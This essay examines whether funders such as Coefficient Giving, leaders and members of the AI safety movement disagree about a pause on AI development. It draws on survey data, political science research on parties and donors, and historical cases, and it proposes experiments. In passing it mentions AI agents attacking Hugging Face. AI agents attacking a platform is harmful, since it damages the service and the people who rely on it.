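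One question listed 14 sub-fields and asked respondents to choose up to three as the most important to direct "significantly more resources" to. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US-China relations ranked highest. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

That may be a rebuke to Coefficient Giving, which more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025, but the question was about additional resources. Someone who thinks technical research should get half the movement's money, and believes it already does, would have left it out. Respondents may also have understood "more" differently. On a related question about which risks deserved more or less effort, one commenter suspected that some people had voted to expand everything while others had assumed that more for one risk meant less for another.

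The ranking doesn't show what the leaders wanted to advocate, either. A supporter of a pause and a supporter of mandatory testing could both have picked advocacy. The organisers hadn't offered a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and one respondent wrote that they would have added one and given it "much more". They ran the survey months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, so some answers may have changed since.

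A commenter made the strongest objection, saying that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared one cluster of views. The guests then received memos by some of the most prominent people with those views, answered a poll, and appeared in the write-up as "leaders and key thinkers" who broadly agreed. The commenter guessed that those views accounted for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

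The organiser replied that the memos had less influence than this implied. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, some that the organisers had highlighted proved less popular, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the memos shaped the answers. But the organiser more or less agreed about who got invited, saying the description was fair for an event focused on existential risk.

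The choice of whom to invite matters more here than the memos do. Suppose the invited cluster makes up 30% of the field, and 30% of the cluster favours a pause, compared with 60% of everyone else. Support across the field is then 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60, or 51%, but a perfectly conducted survey of the summit would find 30%. Another commenter said the cluster left out five groups, including the pause campaigners, academic machine learning researchers and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented.

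Surveys of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run EA's community-building organisations, show how much results can depend on who is invited. In 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to take the survey responded, so non-response could hardly have distorted the result. On average, respondents wanted 47% of EA's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees, who wanted 27% to go to AI safety. Agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas fell by over a point on a seven-point scale.

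EA's leaders probably didn't lose that much interest in AI in a year when it was advancing quickly. The 2024 organisers chose attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, and the 2024 question listed more causes to divide the resources among. Individual answers on AI safety in 2024 ranged from about 5% to 45%, so the average depended heavily on who attended.

The 2023 organisers sent a separate anonymous survey asking how much each person's organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when it set priorities. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the average was 4.4. The average for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1. Only 23 of 45 people responded, and the most deferential may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest. The invitees also included Berger and other Open Philanthropy staff, for whom the question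 hardly makes sense.

Even so, the answers are a reason to be careful about treating leaders' views as independent evidence. If ten organisations follow one foundation's priorities, a survey of their heads partly measures the foundation's view ten times. Agreement between the leaders and their main funder would then be weak evidence that the funder had persuaded anybody.

### The same questions for members

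In May 2025, *Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put the Meta Coordination Forum's questions to readers of the EA Forum. Archived copies of the post preserve the comments but not the vote totals, so nobody can use them to calculate how far readers and leaders disagreed.

The totals would have settled little anyway. The voters chose themselves, and Aldred's setup error closed all but two of the polls within about two days. If 50 people had voted and had been a random sample of members, their average on promoting AI safety would have had a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, assuming their opinions varied as much as leaders' did in 2023. But the two groups of leaders had already differed by more than a point, so a researcher could have found a one-point gap between leaders and members, or no gap, depending on which year's leaders they used.

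The comments also show that a vote can represent an opinion poorly. One reader thought people in AI safety should adopt EA principles, but he disagreed with the statement that EA should try to make them a core part of the field because he didn't think trying to instil them would be worthwhile. Two others disagreed with promoting AI safety above other EA ideas, one because he thought human-level AI was a long way off and the other because the phrase "other EA ideas" was too broad. None of the questions concerned a pause.

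A better comparison is available from 2024, when both the forum's attendees and the respondents to the EA Survey said how EA should divide its resources among broad causes:

| | Leaders at the forum | Highly engaged members | All survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 45.2% | 38.9% | 35.0% |
| Near-term human causes | 22.6% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

Leaders gave longtermist causes about 10 percentage points more than survey respondents did, and 6 points more than highly engaged members did. There were 25 leaders, and their answers ranged from about 25% to 80%, so chance alone could produce the 6-point difference. Engagement seems to explain a good part of the 10-point gap, since highly engaged members' answers fell between those of the other two groups.

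The size of the gap again depends on which leaders the researcher uses. The 2023 attendees wanted about 74% of resources to go to existential risk and other ways of improving the long-term future. Using their answers would make the gap with survey respondents nearly 40 points instead of 10, although the 2023 survey divided the causes differently.

An earlier comparison found hardly any gap. In the 2019 EA Survey, about 450 people who put themselves at the top of the engagement scale chose a top cause. At that year's Leaders Forum, about 30 people gave their ideal division of resources. The answers lined up well, except that the survey group put more weight on research into which causes to prioritise. But the two questions were different. If 60% of people name AI as the top cause, they don't necessarily want it to get 60% of the money.

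Leaders seem somewhat keener on longtermist causes than the average member, but neither this nor the surveys of members shows which group is keener on a pause.

### Reading opinions from grants

Grants seem like better evidence of what funders want than their statements, because grants cost them money. A single grant can be informative, but a refusal usually isn't.

Take a hypothetical foundation that funds 10% of the pause groups that apply if it favours a pause, and 1% if it opposes one. A researcher who starts out thinking the two equally likely learns that the foundation has turned a pause group down. The probability of that was 0.90 if the foundation favours a pause and 0.99 if it opposes one. The chance that it opposes one is now:

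0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = **52%**

The refusal raises the estimated chance that the foundation opposes a pause by only 2 points, because the foundation refuses nearly everyone. If it had funded the group, that chance would have dropped to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 9%. Refusals of ten pause groups would raise it to 72% if they were independent, but all ten may have had the same cause, such as a worry about tone or an overworked grantmaker.

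Muehlhauser says much the same without the arithmetic. His team declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, and he wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Grants can also mislead, since the foundation has paid hundreds of people who disagree with its basic premises, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A grant to a pause group would show that the foundation was willing to fund the case for a pause, but it might still think the case was wrong.

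Tax law is one reason a foundation might not fund a policy it likes. Moskovitz and Tuna give through the Good Ventures Foundation, which InfluenceWatch, a conservative think tank's guide to political donors, lists as a private foundation. American private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying, but they can make general grants to charities that lobby. Those charities also face limits. Under the test many of them choose, a charity can spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, and only a quarter of that allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. A budget of $440,000, which PauseAI US projected for a year without major expansion, would allow $88,000 for lobbying, including up to $22,000 for urging the public to contact legislators. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count towards either limit.

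The law can explain why a foundation wouldn't pay for a campaign to pass a particular pause bill. But the same rules cover groups that lobby for mandatory testing and groups that lobby for a pause, so the law can't explain why a foundation would support only the testing groups.

Doubts about the applicant could explain that difference. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, answered questions online about several advocacy groups. The employee liked a protest where PauseAI gave Meta staff copies of an academic paper, and thought that raising public awareness of catastrophic risk was good. But they worried that pause activists sometimes overstate or simplify their claims, and that calling for a pause might backfire with the experts policymakers trust. They also said they were personally excited about much more advocacy than they thought the foundation should fund.

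Another possible reason is that a different funder suits the group better. Muehlhauser's team advised more than 20 other donors in 2024, and he noted that some organisations prefer money from people without the foundation's past or present connections to AI companies. A group that protests outside those companies would be an obvious example. Staff may also lack the time to investigate. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

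### When donors and staff disagree

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and added that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". Staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but the foundation explained in *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the decision, that the donors didn't plan to fund this. In October 2025, the foundation reported that Good Ventures was open to it again, and to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Anyone who had inferred the staff's views on digital minds from the 2024 grants would have wrongly concluded that they weren't interested in the question.

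In that discussion, Moskovitz confirmed the split, telling a critic that many people at the foundation agreed with the critic rather than with him. He said that every area he funded took energy as well as money, and gave the example of his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work. Many readers had taken his earlier reference to his "attack surface" to mean his public image, but he explained that he had meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate every line he drew.

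Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, gives reputation a much larger role. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about it around 2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. Habryka isn't neutral, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding part of his organisation's work. The foundation sent the podcast a written response. But his account and Moskovitz's both imply that a donor could refuse to fund something without thinking it was a bad idea.

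Moskovitz later deleted his forum account and comments, which survive only in copies. Researchers who rely on what funders say online should save it when they find it.

This leaves at least two opinions to establish at Coefficient Giving. The staff's published statements lean towards binding regulation, and at least one former leader would have paused AI development worldwide if he could. What Moskovitz and Tuna think about a pause is much less clear, and a list of their grants won't show it.

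### Holly Elmore's account

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, organised EA groups at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities before leaving to campaign for a pause. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, does not support her cause, and she says it gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She is now convinced that its staff lied to her and were serving Anthropic's interests, and that many effective altruists followed the staff's lead.

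Her account is first-hand evidence that the foundation turned her down and that its explanation didn't convince her, but she is inferring its motive. Karnofsky's disclosure confirms the ties she has in mind. But he also said publicly that same year that he would pause the world if he could, which he would be unlikely to write on Anthropic's behalf. Muehlhauser says that organisations his team has supported regularly propose policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seem to oppose.

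The foundation's public explanations don't refute her either. Muehlhauser was writing about refusals in general, and the employee who worried about overstated claims was speaking personally. Neither was explaining the decision about Elmore. PauseAI US got money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This fits equally well with her story, in which the largest funder was hostile and others stepped in, and with Muehlhauser's statement that different funders suit different groups.

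An experiment could separate Coefficient Giving's view of a pause from its view of the people who campaign for one. A researcher would write short, fictional grant proposals and randomly vary the policy, the applicant's track record, the tone of the campaign and the share of the budget spent on lobbying. If each of the foundation's 43 AI grantmakers anonymously gave eight proposals a score out of 10, half for a pause and half for mandatory testing, there would be 344 scores. If the scores were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average penalty for proposing a pause would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

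Moskovitz and Tuna would have to score the proposals separately, and their answers couldn't be anonymous because there are only two of them. If the staff scored pause proposals lower than otherwise identical ones, Elmore would be right that the policy itself was the obstacle, though not necessarily about the reason. If the gap disappeared for applicants with a strong record and a careful tone, the staff's doubts would be about the campaigners.

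## Why funders, leaders and members come to differ

Holly Elmore blames Open Philanthropy's refusal to support a pause on its ties to Anthropic. Funders and members may also differ for other reasons. People with different views may take different jobs, or the jobs may change their views. Funders may misjudge what members want, or know things that members don't. Each cause should produce a different pattern in survey data. Most of the research is about political parties, so applying it to a movement whose donors never face an election requires some care.

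### Are activists more radical than leaders?

In 1973 the political scientist John May argued that a party's most radical people are in its middle ranks. *Are Party Activists the Party Extremists?* (Narud and Skare, 1999) sets out his reasoning. Leaders want to keep their offices, so they stay close to the voters who can remove them. Local organisers and activists are mostly volunteers with no office to lose, so they can stick to their principles. People who only vote for the party are the most moderate. His claim is known as the law of curvilinear disparity, because a graph of radicalism by rank would rise and then fall.

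Volunteers who travel to Washington to lobby for a pause fit May's description of activists quite well. The heads of AI policy groups also have something like an electorate, since they need congressional offices to keep inviting them back. But donors don't need anyone's vote, so his argument gives no reason to expect moderation from them.

The law has also found little support in studies of parties, where it ought to work best. Narud and Skare compared Norwegian MPs, party members who helped to choose candidates, and voters around the 1993 election. They looked for radical activists on the issues each party cared about most, such as religion for the Christian People's Party, and found very little support for the law. Earlier British studies, including one by Pippa Norris in 1995, had given it only limited support. *From May's Laws to May's legacy*, a Dutch comparison of voters, members and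 MPs, concludes that researchers should dismiss the law, and *The law of curvilinear disparities revisited* (Belchior and Freire, 2017) describes it as "mainly refuted".

British data suggest why no single rule works. *Mind the values gap* (Bale, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of Labour and Conservative members taken just after the 2019 election and a survey of MPs from early 2020. In these surveys, 92% of Labour members and 71% of Labour MPs agreed that there is one law for the rich and another for the poor, compared with 22% of Conservative members and 5% of Conservative MPs (UnHerd, 2020). Almost three-quarters of voters agreed (Research Live, 2020). Labour's members were therefore further from the average voter than its MPs were, as May would have predicted, but Conservative MPs were further from the average voter than their party's members.

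Labour MPs were less left-wing than Labour members about wealth but more liberal about culture. Bale reports in *Should No10 prepare for a war on woke?* that 17% of Labour members thought young people lack respect for traditional British values, compared with 9% of Labour MPs. Wager, Bale and colleagues (2022) find in *The Death of May's Law* that both parties' MPs are much closer to their members than to their voters.

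Leaders can even be more radical than the people who choose them. *Why party leaders are more extreme than their members* (McGann, Grofman and Koetzle, 2002) tries to explain this in the US House of Representatives, using a model of elections that eliminate one candidate at a time. In the 2024 surveys of cause priorities in effective altruism, leaders were the keenest on longtermist causes, followed by highly engaged members and then other members, a pattern that doesn't fit May's curve.

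### Disagreement inside Swedish parties

Some disagreement with leaders is normal even among people who pay to belong. In *Is Everyone Enjoying the Party?*, Kölln and Polk (2016) surveyed 10,392 members of seven Swedish parties, using a questionnaire that the parties emailed to their membership lists. Members placed themselves and their party on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. Only about a third gave themselves and the party the same score, and around 36% placed themselves at least two points away. Members who had held local office, the survey's closest match to May's activists, reported no greater distance than the rest.

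This is only an indirect test of May's law, because the distance between a member and the party is the same whether the member is more radical or more moderate. The distance also depends on where members think the party stands. Response rates were only about 10% to 18%, and members unhappy with their party may be unusually keen or reluctant to answer its emails.

Members who felt strongly attached to the party, or who thought their role was to support the leadership's decisions, reported the smallest distances. The published version of the research, *Emancipated party members* (Kölln and Polk, 2017), describes the members who disagree as "emancipated", meaning more interested in politics and more independent in how they see their role. Effective altruism recruits many people like that, so if a third of its members disagree with the main funder, that doesn't necessarily mean something has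 gone wrong.

Members who disagree with their party are somewhat more likely to consider joining another. Kölln and Polk (2016), in *Evidence from Sweden how internal disagreements affect the success of political parties*, report that more than 18% of members at least sometimes considered doing so, compared with 22% of those who disagreed with their own party.

### Whether jobs change people's views

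The sociologist Robert Michels thought that organisations themselves separate leaders from members. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party before the First World War, which preached democracy but had come under the control of its officials. They ran its newspapers, set its agenda and had skills that ordinary members lacked. Their salaries also depended on the party's survival, which made them wary of anything that might provoke the state into banning it. Schumacher and Giger summarise his "iron law of oligarchy" as the claim that bureaucracy inevitably strengthens leaders against members and lets the leaders use the party for their own ends.

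The best-known exception is an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman tried to explain why it had two internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office. They interviewed several hundred printers in New York and found conditions that most unions lacked. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so an official who lost an election could return to the print shop without much hardship. Printers also spent much of their free time together in clubs that the leadership didn't control, where an opposition could organise.

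Members of the AI safety movement have plenty of forums and conferences where they can organise opposition, but they cannot vote a grantmaker out. Leaders who oppose a funder can also lose their jobs. If a small charity loses its main grant after its head quarrels publicly with the funder, the whole staff may be out of work.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether a job changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. Suppose 30% of foundation staff favour a pause, compared with 60% of members. If 30% of those staff favoured one when they were hired, the foundation recruits people whose views already differ from the members'. If 60% did, the job, or the colleagues and information that came with it, has changed many of the staff's views.

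To settle this, it would be better to survey all job applicants when they apply and again two years later than to ask staff what they used to think. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If support for a pause falls as much among rejected applicants as among those hired, the cause is probably something that affected both groups, such as a change in the news about China.

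Weak evidence suggests that optimists are more likely to become leaders in AI safety. In 2024, about 125 researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, answered a survey that included a personality questionnaire. The 18% who helped to lead organisations were unusually optimistic about life in general, though they numbered only about 22. Founding an organisation probably appeals to optimists. Optimists may also expect technical research to succeed without a pause in AI development, but this is a guess.

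### Self-interest and outlook

Several of the movement's largest donors made their money in technology, so it helps to know what technology founders think about regulation. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) invited 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies to take a survey in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16%) responded, and the researchers analysed the roughly 600 responses from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

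The founders were mostly Democrats, and 83% of the founders supported higher taxes on people who make over $1 million a year, while 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% thought the government shouldn't regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. While 74% of the founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, 18% of Democratic donors did. On regulation overall, the founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans.

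Self-interest can't easily explain that combination. Most of the founders were millionaires, so the taxes they supported could cost them money. They also disliked regulation of industries other than technology. Broockman and colleagues think that people who go into technology already tend to trust markets and entrepreneurs. In a separate survey of Stanford undergraduates, computer science majors shared many of the founders' views, while biology majors did not. This is good evidence for their view, but it isn't conclusive, because a computer science student who hopes to start a company already has a reason to dislike rules for companies. Broockman told Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest surely explains some of the founders' views.

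The survey doesn't show what any particular donor thinks. Even if the movement had only three large funders, picked at random from the founders in the survey, the probability that all three opposed strict regulation of Uber would be just 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Jaan Tallinn, for example, made his money in technology and wants a global off-switch for data centres. Someone could also oppose strict regulation of taxi apps and still want the government to restrict a technology that might kill everyone.

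To tell whether funders oppose a pause on AI out of self-interest or a general distrust of regulation, a researcher could ask them about strict rules for an industry in which they own nothing, such as a ban on the riskiest virus research. Funders who opposed both would probably distrust regulation in general. Those who accepted the ban but opposed a pause might be acting out of self-interest, or they might think a virus ban is easier to enforce. The researcher could also check whether donors with large holdings in AI companies oppose a pause more than donors with none, and whether donors change their views after selling their shares.

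### What political donors want

American party donors are the closest parallel to a movement's funders, because researchers can compare them with a party's ordinary supporters on the same questions. In *What Do Donors Want?*, Broockman and Malhotra (2019) wrote to 16,400 people who had given money to only one party, half of them from the top 1% of donors, and got 1,152 responses. They scored each person's answers from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

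| | Economic issues | Social issues |
|---|---|---|
| Republican donors, compared with Republican citizens | 0.15 more conservative | 0.03 more conservative |
| Democratic donors, compared with Democratic citizens | 0.12 more liberal | 0.27 more liberal |

The 0.15 gap is about as large as the one between Republican and Democratic citizens on economic issues. For example, 52% of Republican donors strongly disagreed that the government should make sure everyone has health insurance, compared with 23% of Republican citizens. Among Democrats, 80% of citizens supported the death penalty, compared with 40% of donors. Broockman and Malhotra found the same general pattern in a separate survey from 2012.

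Two influences shape donors' political views. People who give money to a party tend to hold its views more strongly than people who don't. Donors are also richer and better educated than other supporters, which tends to make people more conservative on economics and more liberal on social issues. Both influences push Republican donors to the right on taxes, but they conflict on abortion. Both push Democratic donors to the left on social issues, but they conflict on taxes.

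The same reasoning suggests that the gap between funders and members in AI safety depends on the policy. People who give away much of a fortune to prevent an AI disaster are presumably more worried than the average member, which should make them keener on strong measures. But they may also share the typical founder's dislike of regulation, which would count against a pause but not against paying for research. If so, they might be keener than members on technical research and less keen on a pause, even though they worry more about the danger. The questionnaire's items on money and policy would test this.

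Donors can also pull leaders away from everyone else. In the Niskanen Center's *How donor opinion distorts American parties*, the political scientist Jordan Kujala reports that donors make candidates less consistent with the views of their electorates. A charity director who repeats a funder's policy could differ from the charity's supporters for the same reason.

### Misjudging what other people want

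A foundation that wants to follow its movement's members still has to know what they want. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses about constituents' views on nine issues with estimates of the constituents' actual views. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than the estimates showed, and Republicans made larger errors. In the 2014 data, politicians who called themselves extremely conservative were off by an average of 28 percentage points, and those who called themselves liberal were off by 16.

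One possible reason is that politicians hear more from conservatives. In 2012, 23% of Republicans said they had contacted their member of Congress, compared with 18% of Democrats. Grantmakers may have a worse version of this problem, because they hear a lot from applicants, who want their money and so have a reason to sound agreeable.

Senior congressional staff make similar mistakes. When about a hundred of them estimated their constituents' views on issues such as gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide, those who relied most on business and conservative groups for information were the least accurate. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Foundation staff have a similar role, since donors like Moskovitz and Tuna learn about the movement partly through them.

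The false consensus effect is the assumption that others share one's view. A guest on the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* says this effect is persistent and fairly large among American elites. Warning officials about it has made them less likely to overestimate support for policies they like, but no better at identifying which side has the majority.

### How effective altruists misjudged each other

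Members can be wrong about their own community too. In 2024, alongside the survey of alignment researchers, about 250 effective altruists rated how promising they found various causes and predicted how the community would rate them. The survey was aimed mainly at people who spent more than five hours a week working on a cause. Respondents gave AI and other existential risks an average of 3.84 out of 5, but predicted that the community would give them 4.43. About 25% thought longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, while the predictions implied that more than 40% did.

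The survey was meant for people who weren't doing technical alignment research, so it left out many of those most worried about AI. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, so this omission could explain some of their error, but probably not all of it. Even if everyone left out had given AI the maximum score of 5, they would have to make up 51% of the community to raise its average to 4.43 ((4.43 − 3.84) / (5 − 3.84) ≈ 0.51).

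A more serious problem is that the 250 may not have been typical of the people the survey did cover. Most of them had found it through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A researcher from Rethink Priorities objected that respondents to its larger surveys rated AI risk close to global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and that the most engaged members were keenest on AI. The two sets of questions differed, since one let people call every cause promising and the other made them divide money among causes. Still, if the community was keener on AI than these 250 people, its members' predictions were more accurate than the survey suggested.

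The predictions were closer to the main funders' spending than to the respondents' ratings of the causes. One explanation is that people infer what the community believes from what gets funded. If so, a funder's priorities could look like a consensus, and members who disagreed might keep quiet because they thought they were alone.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed also agreed that they supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This is some of the most direct evidence about what the rank and file want, but it has serious limits. The respondents chose whether to take part, and even a random sample of 125 would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The statement also combines a pause with a slowdown, and agreement probably meant more in 2024, before the heads of AI companies endorsed slowing down.

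A researcher can test whether misjudgement contributes to the gap by first comparing funders' guesses about members' views with members' answers. Suppose grantmakers guess that 20% of members want an immediate pause, when 50% do. The researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of the grantmakers the real figure, then ask all of them how they would divide the next $100 million. If those who learned the figure would give more to pause campaigns than the others, the misjudgement was affecting their decisions. If both groups would give the same amount, the grantmakers may have other reasons for their choices. Coefficient Giving has only 43 AI grantmakers, so an experiment there could detect only a large effect.

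### Following the leader

When funders and members agree, the members may have got their views from the funders. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people, taken before and after an issue became prominent. He found that voters who already liked a politician often learned what the politician's policy was and then adopted it. If voters chose politicians for their policies, those who disagreed with a candidate on the issue should have moved away, but this was uncommon.

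A single survey of the AI safety movement would not show who influences whom. If 70% of members and 70% of leaders opposed a pause, the leaders might be representing the members, or the members might be copying the leaders. Copying is plausible, at least near the top, because some organisation heads admitted to deferring to Open Philanthropy in 2023.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 would have been a good test of whether members take their views from people they trust. A researcher could have asked the same members in August and again in October whether they favoured a slowdown, a pause or neither. If support for a slowdown without a pause had risen mainly among those who already trusted Amodei, they would probably have been following him. If it had risen just as much among those who distrusted him, his arguments or the attack on Hugging Face would have been a better explanation.

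### Giving both sides the same information

Funders sometimes disagree with members for the more respectable reason that they know more. A grantmaker may have spent years reading about whether inspectors could detect a secret data centre in China, while a volunteer has not. But the volunteer might reply that the grantmaker has also spent those years talking to people at AI companies, and may have been swayed by them.

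Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, can help to settle this. The organisers first survey a random sample of people. Participants then read a briefing that advocates on every side have checked for fairness, discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they take the same survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the briefing or discussions, so the organisers can subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

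Suppose 60% of members and 20% of foundation staff favour an immediate pause. After a weekend of deliberation, support is 45% among the members and 25% among the staff, so the gap has narrowed from 40 points to 20. But a news story that weekend also lowers support among members in the control group from 60% to 55%. If staff support would otherwise have stayed at 20%, the gap would have been 35 points without deliberation, so deliberation removed 15 points. The remaining 20 points are more likely to come from different values, interests or judgements about evidence that both groups have now seen.

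With 150 members deliberating and 150 in the control group, a simple comparison of their final answers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a difference between 45% and 55% could be due to chance. Adjusting for each person's first answer would reduce the margin, but a movement would still need several hundred willing people to detect anything smaller than a large effect.

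A reasonable objection to the method is that people in a discussion group may change their minds to fit in, especially if a volunteer shares a table with someone who decides on grants. Keeping the two groups at separate tables and collecting answers anonymously would help. Writing the briefing is harder. Pause campaigners and foundation staff disagree about whether a treaty could be enforced and how far American companies are ahead of China, so there may be no agreed set of facts to give participants. In that case, the briefing can at least include the strongest evidence for each position.

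### Republican donors, voters and state AI laws

Republicans also disagree among themselves about pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law, and their donors and ordinary supporters may want different AI policies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

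The Senate vote isn't a good measure of opinion, even among senators. Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Opponents of the provision published polls in 2025 that showed Republican voters on their side, but the answers probably depend on whether the pollster describes pre-emption as replacing fifty sets of rules with one or as stopping states from protecting children. Trump's support may also have changed some Republicans' minds since then.

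Evidence about Republican donors is even thinner. Fewer than 1% of Americans give more than $200 to political campaigns in an election cycle, so an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would typically include fewer than ten such donors from both parties combined. Broockman and Malhotra surveyed donors in 2017, long before this dispute, so their results can suggest what to expect but can't show what donors think about pre-emption.

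It suggests that the gap between Republican donors and voters depends on how Republicans see pre-emption. If they see it as business regulation, donors should favour it considerably more than voters do. If they see it mainly as a question about children and families, the gap should be small, because Republican donors and voters hold similar views on social issues.

Self-interest is easier to test here than in AI safety because most Republican donors don't run AI companies. AI investors and executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national approach to AI. If a donor who owns car dealerships in Ohio supports pre-emption as strongly as these investors do, the cause is more likely to be a general dislike of regulation, whereas self-interest is more likely if only the investors support it.

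Republican politicians might also support pre-emption because they misjudge their voters. Broockman and Skovron's results suggest these politicians would overestimate how many of their constituents oppose regulation. Researchers could test this by asking state legislators to guess their constituents' views on pre-emption and comparing the guesses with a poll in each district.

A new donor survey would be fairly cheap. Broockman and Malhotra sent 8,200 letters to Republican donors. If a new mailing of that size got the same 7% response rate, about 574 donors would reply, enough to measure support for pre-emption to within about 4 points if those donors were typical. The same question would have to go to Republican voters in the same week, and half of each group should see pre-emption described as a national standard and half as a limit on what states can do. Asking everyone again after Trump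 or Congress next acts on state laws would show whether the voters had moved towards Trump.

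## How a gap between funders and members changes strategy

A foundation that prefers mandatory testing to a pause can weaken the campaign for a pause without telling campaigners to stop. If it keeps funding the groups it agrees with, the others may close, tone down their proposals or lose staff to richer rivals.

### How money steers a movement

Suppose a movement starts with ten groups that lobby officials in private and ten that organise protests. Each year the main funder renews 90% of the lobbying groups' grants and 60% of the protest groups', and any group that loses its grant closes. After five years about six lobbying groups remain (10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9), but fewer than one protest group (10 × 0.6⁵ = 0.8). Protest groups have fallen from half of the movement's organisations to about 12%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the funder renewed most of the protest groups' grants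 every year.

Foundations may generally prefer professional tactics. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026), a discussion on a blog about the history of philanthropy, says they favour gradual change and technical expertise, and are more interested in persuading elites than in engaging the public. One practical reason is that a grantmaker can read a policy report in an afternoon, but can't easily tell whether a group's volunteers will still be turning up next year.

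Tax law may push in the same direction. According to HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025), American non-profit law steers foundations away from unions but still favours lawsuits. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, the legal historian Witt (2025) doubts that this changes strategy much. He argues that if a movement needs lawsuits and organising together, a subsidy for one frees up money for both. But he accepts that a subsidy can strengthen one faction when a movement disagrees about the right mix of the two. The AI safety movement does disagree about this, so a subsidy could strengthen one of its factions.

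Applicants can also censor themselves. Suppose a funder would approve 30% of proposals whether or not they mentioned a pause, but applicants believe that mentioning one would cut their chances to 10%, so they all leave it out. The funder then sees no pause proposals and concludes that nobody wants to work on a pause. Grant records would show nothing unusual, because the applicants dropped the idea before they applied.

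An organiser writing in The Forge, a magazine for community organisers, recalls a milder case. A press conference seemed harmless but distracted from ideas the local coalition had developed and thought would work better. The organiser calls this a crash course in how funders relate to strategy.

Members who dislike the result can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A union loses dues when members leave, but a charity funded entirely by one foundation loses no money, so its managers have less reason to notice. Exit can also weaken voice. If 40 of a group's 100 members want a pause and 20 of those 40 leave, support for a pause within the group falls from 40% to 25%. Those who leave may help their cause more by starting a rival group, if someone will fund it.

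### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-known case of a funder redirecting a movement is that of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) uses this case to develop the idea of movement capture, in which a funder uses its resources to shift a movement's agenda away from what its members would choose.

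Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often four subjects came up. Lynching and other racial violence came up more than education, labour or voting in every year until 1931. Mentions of education then rose sharply, and education became the focus of the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation.

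Francis attributes the change largely to the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund, which the young heir Charles Garland had endowed with about $1 million. In 1922 the fund gave $2,500 to the NAACP's campaign for a federal law against lynching. Its policy then was not to shape its grantees' plans. In 1929 its board stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored.

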